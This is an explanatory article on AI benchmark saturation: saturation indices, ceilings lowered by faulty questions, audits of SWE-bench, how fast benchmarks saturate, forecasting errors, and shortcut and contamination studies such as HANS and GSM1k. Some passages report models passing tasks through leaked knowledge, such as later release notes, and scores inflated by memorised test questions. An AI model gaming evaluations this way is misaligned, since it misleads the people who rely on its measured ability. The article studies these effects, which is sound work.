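Suppose the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best 91% on a test with 10,000 items. The values of s(1 − s) are 0.0651 and 0.0819, which sum to 0.147. Dividing by the effective size of 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. The gap is 2 points, so R is 0.52 and S is about 0.76, which counts as high saturation.

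These categories don't match the usual test of significance. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as statistically similar if the gap between them is at most 1.96 standard errors, a common threshold. S is only 0.02 at that gap, so a benchmark can be in the "low" category even though its best models are statistically similar by this test. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Akhtar and colleagues say it has strong power to separate models, but the gap between its best models is 1.23 standard errors.

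### The choice of exponent

Using the square root of the test size instead of the full test size greatly changes the result. If all 10,000 items count in the example above, the standard error falls from 3.8 points to 0.38, R rises to 5.2, and S is practically zero. By ordinary statistics, a gap of 200 questions on a test this long is almost certainly real, but the index puts the benchmark in its second-highest category of saturation.

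Akhtar and colleagues chose the exponent because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. They argue that using the raw sizes would make S artificially low for the largest benchmarks. That justifies making the numbers comparable, but it doesn't show that 10,000 questions carry only as much information as 100. A better argument for some discount is that scores also vary with the prompt and the testing software. A longer test doesn't reduce this variation, and the square root allows for it crudely.

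Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 1 multiplies R by the fourth root of n, which is 10 for a test with 10,000 items and 4.7 for one with 500. The table shows the effect of this change on five benchmarks that the paper uses as illustrations.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, points | S with exponent 0.5 | S with exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
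| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | Almost 0 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | Almost 0 (very low) |

The five benchmarks in the table stay in the same order, but all of them change category. Across all 60 benchmarks, the rankings under the two exponents have a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks keep their category. Akhtar and colleagues say that most changes in their sensitivity tests were to a neighboring category, though three of the five benchmarks in the table move further. When the first model is compared with the third instead of the fifth, only 48.3% of benchmarks keep their category.

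The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for labeling individual ones. The paper's count of saturated benchmarks, 29 out of 60, also depends on the exponent.

Counting every item would not fully fix the problem, because chance alone spreads out the scores of equally good models. If five such models made independent errors, the first- and fifth-ranked would be about 1.6 standard errors apart on average, which corresponds to an S of about 0.07, or "low" saturation. The gap on MATH-500 is 1.4 standard errors when all 500 items count, so its "low" rating in the last column is consistent with five equally good models. A version of S that used the full test size would need different categories.

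The formula also assumes that a score is an average over a fixed set of items. Akhtar and colleagues warn that ratings by judges need their own estimate of uncertainty. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has since extended the index to seven writing benchmarks, where quality is largely a matter of judgment, so those results need extra caution.

### The missing test of the ceiling

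Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires scores close to the ceiling, but their index doesn't measure this. It uses the best model's score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index value (S) in the table, although its best models score only about 79%. They describe LiveBench as probably stagnated in the paper's discussion, but still classify it as "very high saturation".

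For the same gap between systems, S is higher when scores are near the middle of the range. Suppose the first and fifth systems on a 100-item test score 34% and 33%, close to the record on ARC-AGI-1 during its plateau. S would be 0.998. If they scored 99% and 98%, S would be 0.97. The difference arises because s(1 − s) is largest at 50%, so the estimated noise is larger for the first pair. A test on which models have stalled at about a third of the marks can therefore rank as more saturated than one on which they score almost full marks.

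Researchers need a separate estimate of the highest achievable score to distinguish saturation from stagnation. An estimate of 100% is too high for a benchmark with mistakes in its questions or answer key.

### How faulty questions lower the ceiling

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong and models get no credit on those questions. The highest possible score is then 90%. A model that answers 99% of the remaining questions correctly scores 89.1%, and one that answers 97% correctly scores 87.3%. The second model makes three times as many real mistakes, but a reader who assumes the maximum is 100% could conclude that the models are similar and that both can still improve by more than 10 percentage points.

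*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2025) estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. The estimate is based on MMLU-Redux, a hand-checked set of 5,700 questions, 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. A perfectly informed model that was marked wrong on every flawed question would score about 93.5%. In practice it would probably score somewhat higher, because a model can still choose the expected option on a badly worded question.

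Vendrow and colleagues (2025), at MIT, produced GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. They ran several leading models on the original questions and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. They corrected some answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or badly written. On the original test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama model each made 45 errors. On the cleaned version, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. The faulty questions had hidden this difference, making the test seem saturated for these two models before it was.

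Epoch AI reviewed FrontierMath, its own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and in 2026 published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The highest possible score before the correction could still have been above 58%, because a problem can contain an error and still have the right final answer. The error rate suggests that specialist questions are no less prone to mistakes than school arithmetic, and that few people can notice them.

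### The audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests programming with real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests check whether the change works. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset meant to exclude bad problems. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

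Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

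OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular implementation. For example, one problem's tests required a specific function name that was not in the bug report, which caused many correct solutions to fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behavior that was not in the problem description. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

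The 59.4% is a share of the hardest problems and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If all 82 were impossible and every other problem was sound, the ceiling would be about 84%, 3 points above the top score. In that case, much of the apparent stagnation could have been saturation.

Even this ceiling is not firm, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model used knowledge of the project's later release notes. A model that has seen the original fix can guess an arbitrary name that the report leaves out, so a score above the estimated ceiling can indicate contamination.

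OpenAI's method was also likely to miss one kind of error. Because the engineers examined problems that o3 often failed, they could find tests that reject correct solutions but had little chance of finding tests that accept incorrect ones. GSM8K-Platinum has a similar limitation, because its reviewers would not have inspected a question if every model gave the same wrong answer as the reference.

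OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. By then, top scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, as the news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Developers had written the tests to verify one specific change, so the tests were often too strict for judging other solutions, a familiar fault.

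The best model's score of 80.3% means that it passed at least a third of the 30% of public tasks estimated to be broken. Some of the broken tasks are therefore solvable, so the estimate doesn't put a 70% ceiling on scores. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes one person's audit of the whole set, which classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. That would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%, a range that includes the top score. Depending on which end is right, the best model either has a few points left to gain or is already passing tasks that should be unsolvable.

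## How quickly benchmarks saturate and what sets the pace

Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight months, which was fast even by recent standards. But most of the best-known language benchmarks have gone from hard to nearly saturated within about four years of launch, and several took less than two.

### Seven benchmarks since 2018

The table follows seven benchmarks from launch to a later record. An asterisk marks a score on a changed set of questions.

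| Benchmark | Launch | Best score then | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 88.4 (July 2019) | 15 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 90.3 (January 2021) | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 86.4% (March 2023) | 30 months |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 99.2%* (April 2025) | 49 months |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% | 87.7% (July 2025) | 20 months |
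| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Below 10% | About 38%* (early 2026) | About a year |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6%* (September 2026) | 14 months |

The MMLU scores are for GPT-3 and GPT-4 with solved examples in the prompt. Later models scored a few points higher, but the test's faulty questions left little room for improvement after GPT-4. The scores for MATH and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, come from Akhtar and colleagues. For these two tests, the later date is when the record-setting model was released. The later MATH score is on MATH-500.

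Akhtar and colleagues report a gap of 11.4 points between the first- and fifth-ranked models on Humanity's Last Exam, with a standard error of 9.26 points by their formula. Together these figures imply a best score of about 38%. A score of 74% would also fit, but no model was near it then. The exam had 3,000 questions at launch and 2,500 in their study.

Scores changed the most on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports a score of about 5% on the original 50 problems and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a corrected set of 43. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

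The last column is only a rough guide to speed because scores rose by different amounts on each benchmark. Scores on GLUE rose 18 points in 15 months, while those on MATH rose across almost the whole scale in 49 months.

By late 2026 these tests had largely dropped out of the comparisons that developers and analysts care about. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the method behind a widely used ranking of models, lists GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests, although a version of the last, HLE-Diamond, is still in the current index. The index also includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, while version 2.1 is already a legacy test, though the first Terminal-Bench dates only from April 2025. A legacy label doesn't prove saturation, since a test can also be too expensive or too faulty to keep. None of the seven tests is among the benchmarks in OpenAI's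 launch charts for GPT-6.2, as listed in thezvi's review from late November 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 prompts that people find easy. By the usual measure, the test was close to saturation when it was released, with the top five models getting 96% to 98% right on single attempts. The same models scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on a stricter measure, which requires consistent success across a family of four related prompts. The choice of scoring rule can therefore determine whether a test is still useful when it is released.

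### From decades to a few years

The best-known evidence that saturation has sped up is a chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) that plots scores on popular benchmarks against estimates of human performance. Kiela and colleagues concluded that models used to take decades to pass the human score, but by then routinely did so within a few years.

Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in 2023. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* explains how they put such different tests on one scale:

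scaled score = (score − human score) / |first score − human score|

Scores can be rescaled so that each benchmark's first published result is −1 and the human score is 0. On GLUE, the best early system scored 70.0 and people scored 87.1, so the 83.9 reached in May 2019 becomes −0.19 and the 88.4 reached in July becomes +0.08.

The scale makes tests comparable, but it depends on the human baseline and the first system's score, which both vary a lot in quality. Models pass a modest human baseline, like the one for SuperGLUE, sooner. A weak first system doesn't change when models pass the baseline, but it makes the curve look steeper because they start further below it.

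Contextual AI also writes that GLUE saturated within a year and SuperGLUE even faster. By the date on which a system first beat the human average, SuperGLUE lasted longer, at 20 months against about 15. The claim makes more sense if it refers to how soon systems came close. The authors do note that the curves became slightly less steep for the harder benchmarks that followed, partly because researchers had started to test models with few or no examples instead of fine-tuning them. (A similar chart by Our World in Data uses the same data, so it is not independent support.)

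Charts like these show a handful of famous tests. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues tried to be comprehensive in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), which covers 3,765 language and vision benchmarks from the website Papers With Code. Only about half had results from three or more dates, and many benchmarks never saturate because hardly anyone uses them.

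A clustering program sorted the record curves by shape, using only benchmarks with at least five record scores over at least a year. A benchmark with several metrics could contribute several curves.

| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a late burst | 241 | 22% |

The second group can include benchmarks that are not saturated, because Ott and colleagues rescaled each curve so that its own best result was at the top. A test that stalled at 40% can therefore have the same shape as one that stalled at 99%. Ott and colleagues list three possible reasons for a flat stretch: the test may have reached its ceiling, the technology may have stalled, or researchers may have lost interest.

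Gaps in the data may also distort the shapes, because missing intermediate scores would make a gradual climb look like a burst. To estimate how many records Papers With Code had missed, the team read a random sample of 365 papers that cited 20 of the benchmarks. They found 14 with a record score, which suggested that the site held about a third of all records. With only 14 such papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths.

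Still, more than a fifth of the curves show a late burst, so a flat curve may not stay flat. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* reports minimal progress in 2022 on most of the benchmarks that Stanford's AI Index team examined. On ImageNet, the gain was 0.1 points, after a best score of 91% in 2021. But the record on MATH rose by more than 40 points in 2022.

### Sixty benchmarks at one moment

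Neither survey measures saturation in a way that distinguishes it from a lack of interest in the benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues applied a saturation index to 60 text benchmarks that were between 1 and 114 months old. Their index rises as the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models shrinks relative to the noise. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the benchmarks, 14 of which were in the very high group.

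GPQA Diamond has an index of about 0.80, in the study's "high" category, although the best model still had 12 points to gain. The five best scores run from 82.9% to 87.7%. This index uses the paper's count of 564 questions, but Diamond actually has 198, which would raise it to about 0.88. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credits GPQA with remarkable staying power but calls it clearly saturated by May 2026, two and a half years after its launch.

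Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, but Akhtar and colleagues report that the trend is not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over 60 months old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The percentages and the age groups in their charts are consistent with 12 of 22 older benchmarks being saturated and 9 of 21 (or 12 of 28) younger ones. With groups this small, the 12-point difference has a standard error of about 15 points.

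The more surprising figure is that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old are already saturated. At that rate, nearly all the old ones should be saturated too, but 45% of the benchmarks in the sample that are older than five years remain useful. If the young benchmarks are one year old on average and 43% of the still-useful ones become saturated each year, only about 6% would remain useful after five years (0.57⁵ = 0.06).

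Selection probably explains part of this, because the old benchmarks that developers still report are likely to be the durable ones. The researchers drew most of their candidates from developers' reports between 2022 and late 2025, kept those that appeared in at least five, and required a reasonably current leaderboard. Many tests that models had saturated by 2020 would have disappeared from such reports, though GLUE and SuperGLUE stayed in the sample. Faster recent progress can't explain the pattern, because recent models have been run on the old tests too.

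Tests also differ in how hard they are to saturate. Some old benchmarks may appear unsaturated because their leaderboards are outdated, and the top five places still belong to weak models whose scores are spread out. The share of surviving benchmarks that are saturated is therefore a poor guide to how long a new one will last.

### What protects a test

Benchmark designers have several ideas about how to make benchmarks last, such as keeping the questions secret or asking for written answers. Akhtar and colleagues tested these ideas by comparing groups of benchmarks. The last column of this table gives a rough estimate of how far apart two groups' saturation rates would have to be for the difference to be significant, given the size of the groups.

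| Comparison | Benchmarks | Finding | Difference needed, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or private questions | 52 and 8 | No meaningful difference | 37 |
| Fixed options or open answers | 28 and 31 | No meaningful difference | 26 |
| English only or several languages | 44 and 16 | English ones more saturated, but older | 29 |
| Questions without or with a template | 46 and 14 | No significant difference | 30 |
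| Written by experts or by crowdworkers | 24 and 18 | Crowdworkers' tests more saturated, but older | 31 |
| With or without known faults | 40 and 20 | Faulty ones more saturated, but older | 27 |

The study included eight private benchmarks, so it would probably miss even a large effect, such as secrecy cutting the saturation rate from 50% to 25%. Another version of the paper counts only four private benchmarks, which would raise the difference needed for detection to about 51 percentage points. The researchers reject the idea that secret questions protect a test, but a fairer reading is that the data can't show whether they do.

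Keeping a benchmark's questions secret guards against contamination, but it probably does little to slow saturation, because models can also get better at the task itself. Models reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-1 despite its hidden puzzles. Secret questions still make a high score more trustworthy, whether or not they delay it.

The evidence that expert authorship slows saturation is somewhat stronger. In their abstract, Akhtar and colleagues state without qualification that expert-curated benchmarks resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones. They are more careful in the body of the paper, because the crowdsourced tests are older on average. They still report lower saturation for expert-written tests of similar age, and they name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as tests that resisted saturation despite long exposure. The saturation of ARC-AGI-1 now seems to have been delayed by about seven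 years rather than prevented.

Of the factors in the study, test size and age were the most consistently associated with saturation. Larger tests scored as less saturated, partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions. In the earlier example, scores of 93% and 91% on 10,000 questions gave an index of 0.76. The same scores on 625 questions would give 0.93, because dividing the test size by 16 doubles the estimated noise.

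Longer tests give more precise scores, so it is reasonable for the formula to reward size. But the correlation isn't evidence that size protects a benchmark from saturation, because the index would still depend somewhat on size even if size made no difference to how models' scores spread out. The study's regression on age, size and the other properties explains 88% of the variation in the index, but this is less impressive given that it uses only 60 benchmarks and that the index is computed partly from size.

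A benchmark's age is not part of the formula, so its effect is more informative. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that age matters because developers keep optimizing their models against a fixed target. After adjusting for age, however, they found no significant link between saturation and a benchmark's popularity, measured by citations, growth in citations and appearances in developers' reports. That counts somewhat against their explanation, because developers should optimize hardest for the most popular benchmarks. General progress would be enough to produce the effect of age, since newer models would do better than older ones even on a test that no developer had seen.

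Another idea is to keep changing the questions. Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench, a platform where people write questions that fool a current model and other people check them. A later round repeats the process against a stronger model. ANLI, a dataset made this way, tests whether a model can tell if one text follows from another. Models that scored over 90% on older tests of this skill could not get above 50% on ANLI's second and third rounds.

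Adversarial data collection makes a benchmark's questions harder as models improve, and gets more expensive as it does so. In the later rounds of ANLI, crowdworkers fooled the model in fewer than one in ten attempts. An example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two ordinary datasets. Kiela and colleagues expected such tests to last long enough to justify the cost. In 2023, Contextual AI still described the adversarial datasets on Dynabench as far from solved.

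New questions of the same difficulty don't help in this way. LiveBench's top models bunched together despite its regular updates.

### The arithmetic of a short life

A simple model of scores explains why tests tend to sit near the bottom for a while and then run out quickly. It uses the same S-shaped curve as many of the forecasts of accuracy:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − c₀)))

Here c is the best model's ability on some scale, c₀ is the ability needed to score 50%, and k is the slope of the curve. The log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), are then k(c − c₀), a straight line in c. If the best model's ability grows by g units a year, the log-odds grow by k × g a year.

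The log-odds are −2.2 at a score of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and +2.2 at 90%, so the best score takes 4.4 / (k × g) years to rise from 10% to 90%.

| Slope, k | Yearly progress, g | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.7 |

Doubling the rate of progress halves the useful life of a test, and so does doubling the slope of the curve that relates score to ability. The slope depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the best model starts to get each question right at a certain level of ability, so its score is the share of questions whose level it has reached. If the questions are about equally hard, a small gain in ability is enough for the model to get most of them right, and the curve is steep. The curve is flatter when the questions range from easy to extremely hard, because the model starts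 to get them right a few at a time.

If the questions' difficulties have a standard deviation of σ on the same scale, the slope is about 1.8 / σ and the climb takes about 2.4 × σ / g years. This assumes that the difficulties follow a logistic distribution; a normal distribution gives 2.6 instead of 2.4. A test therefore lasts as long as the best models take to improve by about two and a half standard deviations of its question difficulty.

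The records in the first table give rough values for real tests. For the multiple-choice tests, the calculation first adjusts the scores so that random guessing scores zero.

| Benchmark | Growth in log-odds per year | Implied years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 1.8 | About 2.5 |
| MATH | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5.7 | 0.8 |

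Each row uses only two scores and assumes steady progress and a ceiling of 100%. The estimates are especially sensitive to small changes in scores near that ceiling. If the record on MATH-500 were 98.2% instead of 99.2%, a difference of five questions, the implied time for MATH would be 2.7 years. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a single problem is worth more than two percentage points, and correcting the problems also removed errors that could have held scores down.

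Even so, the gap between four years for MMLU and nine months for FrontierMath Tier 4 is too large to come from rounding. MMLU covers subjects at very different levels, so its questions probably vary more in difficulty than Tier 4's few dozen problems, which were chosen to be extremely hard. Models may also have improved faster in 2025 and 2026, especially in mathematics. These explanations can't be separated using the score record, which gives only the product k × g. Finding g requires comparing the same models on several tests.

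Under this formula, making a new test very hard also gains little time. A benchmark whose best score at launch is 5% takes 5.9 / (k × g) years to reach 95%. If the designers make it hard enough for the first score to be 1%, it takes 7.5 / (k × g) years, or 28% longer. Harder questions delay the rise in scores but don't slow it, and if models improve twice as fast, the delay is also halved.

Scores rise more slowly on a benchmark with a wider range of difficulty, but many of its questions are then too easy or too hard to distinguish between current models. Such a benchmark therefore needs more questions to compare models of similar ability.

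Real progress is less smooth than this. Epoch AI gives the example of GraphWalks, which measures how well a model keeps track of information in very long inputs. Scores were below 40% until Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 80%. That one model raised the top score by at least 1.8 on the log-odds scale, as much as MATH scores rose in an average year.

### How well people foresaw the gains

The creators of benchmarks have often expected them to last longer than they did. According to Kiela and colleagues, GLUE's creators considered solving it beyond the transfer learning methods of the time. That was arguably correct, because the systems that passed the human score used newer methods. The estimate of 10³⁵ parameters for MATH was also a judgment about existing methods, and such judgments are easily mistaken for forecasts of what future models will do.

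Professional forecasters underestimated how quickly scores on MATH and MMLU would rise. In August 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for them to predict the best scores at the end of June 2022. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), his review of the results, reports that their central forecast for MATH was 12.7%, but the record was 50.3%. For MMLU they predicted 57.1%, but Chinchilla had reached 67.6%.

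On the log-odds scale, the forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise by 0.7 from its starting point of 6.9%, but it rose by 2.6, almost four times as much. The whole difference came from Google's Minerva paper, published in the last days of June, just before the deadline. If the deadline had been a week earlier, the published record would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

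Extending the new trend would also have given a poor forecast. A straight line in log-odds through the scores of March 2021 and June 2022 reaches 97% in early 2024, but leading models did not reach that score until around the start of 2025. The jump had come from several improvements that arrived together, and progress after it was slower.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts and from superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts). In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concludes that recent benchmark results suggest a similar bias, with the median expert substantially underestimating progress.

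Doubling every expected gain would have made forecasts more accurate for MATH but not for LogiQA, where scores rose more slowly than Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in 2021. Ott and colleagues, who examined far more performance curves, concluded that gains on particular tasks usually follow no clear pattern, and that both bursts and long flat periods tend to come without warning.

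## What a near-perfect score does and does not show

Models can saturate a test by mastering the task or by easier routes. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, a study of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives two causes of saturation: models have improved, and many test questions have probably ended up in their training data. The score alone can't separate these causes, so researchers have built companion tests on which models that have mastered the task score differently from models that took an easier route.

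### Shortcuts in language inference

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must label the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it, and "neutral" if it could be true or false. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, after reading the premises.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives the example of a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. In the contradictory hypothesis, she is not taking money for any of her sticks, and in the neutral one, she sells them to help provide for her family. Crowdworkers could quickly contradict a sentence by adding "not", or write something that may or may not be true by adding a motive, and they used such tricks often enough to leave a pattern in the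 data.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both, so the classifier should have been right about a third of the time. It did so well that they concluded a system could perform well on these datasets without doing any inference. For SNLI, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports 64% for a classifier based only on which words appear, and 72% for one based on BERT, an early Transformer from Google. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the words that most strongly signal a contradiction.

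Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. The 2024 paper found similar giveaways in three datasets that models had written. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models' sentences seem to share some of these giveaways.

A classifier that never sees the premise proves that a shortcut exists, but a model that reads both sentences might not use it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with a set of 30,000 sentence pairs called HANS. They suspected that models relied on three rules of thumb:

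| Rule | Case where it fails |
|---|---|
| A premise implies any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
| A premise implies any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| A premise implies every clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

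These rules usually work. Among the training examples of MNLI, another crowdsourced dataset, 2,158 pairs agreed with the first rule and 261 contradicted it. In HANS, the rules give the right answer for only half of the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test questions. On HANS, all four answered "entailment" almost every time, so they were nearly perfect on the half of the pairs where that was correct. On most kinds of pairs in the other half, they scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs where the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise.

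People also find these pairs harder than MNLI, but unlike the models, they did about equally well on both kinds. Crowdworkers were right on 75% of the pairs where the hypothesis followed from the premise and 77% of those where it didn't. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT did very well on HANS. Its MNLI score hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%. One version of BERT ignored who had paid whom and the other usually got it right, but the original benchmark could barely tell them apart. (The improvement was partly specific to the added sentence types. When the researchers withheld some types from training, BERT learned to handle certain ones anyway and failed completely on others.)

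The HANS results show that a shortcut can still work on a test set written in the same way as the training set. They are not evidence that current models confuse the doctor with the actor, because BERT learned the task from MNLI's training examples, whereas current models are far larger and usually answer from a prompt.

### Questions in the training data

Contamination can inflate a score even if the questions contain no giveaways. Suppose a model has memorized a share c of a test's questions and could correctly answer a share a of the questions without having seen them. If the memorized questions are typical, its score is:

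score = c + (1 − c) × a

If a model has memorized a fraction c of a test's questions and would otherwise answer a fraction a of the test correctly, memorization raises its score by c × (1 − a). Memorizing a tenth of the test adds 5 points for a model that would otherwise score 50%, but only half a point for one that would score 95%, because the stronger model could have solved most of those questions anyway.

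In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured how much GSM8K scores were inflated by commissioning a new test, GSM1k. Human annotators wrote its 1,205 word problems without help from language models. The researchers matched the problems to GSM8K by the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and kept the set private.

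"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" checked that its new test, GSM1k, was as hard as GSM8K. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a set of five, with the other four from GSM8K, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 GSM1k problems in the same time. GPT-2, which came out before GSM8K, did about equally badly on both.

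| Family | Models | Drop from GSM8K to GSM1k, points |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 |
| Gemini (Google) | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 |

A negative drop means the model did better on the new test. The largest drop, 8.0 points, was for Yi-6B-Chat, a small model that scored 43.7% on GSM8K. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on the new test.

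The drop for any single model is uncertain. With tests of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points for a model that scores around 50%, and a little over 1 point for one that scores around 90%. The drop also depends on the prompt. With different examples and answer format, one version of Phi-3 went from a drop of 4.4 points to a gain of 0.5, while DeepSeek's mathematics model went from a gain of 3.1 to a drop of 6.4. The consistent drops across the Phi and Mistral families are better evidence than any single figure.

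A drop close to zero could also hide a small amount of inflation, because GSM1k may be slightly easier and faulty questions in GSM8K lower strong models' scores by a few points.

Memorization explains only part of the drops. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to drop more, but the correlation was modest. One model dropped 7.2 points even though it gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had learned about GSM8K's solutions indirectly, through the system that scored its reasoning during training. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak by training on very similar problems, or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

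The leading models may have done so well on the new problems because their developers were more careful to remove test questions from the training data, or because the models had become good enough to succeed without having seen those questions. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula above supports this view, since memorization adds little to the score of a model that can already solve the problems. For the same reason, GSM1k can't show whether GPT-4o had seen GSM8K.

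Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6.3 points but still solved half of the new problems.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

A model that understands a word problem should still solve it when the names and numbers change. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a detail that sounds relevant but isn't.

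| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one question with an irrelevant detail, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190. Two models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally.

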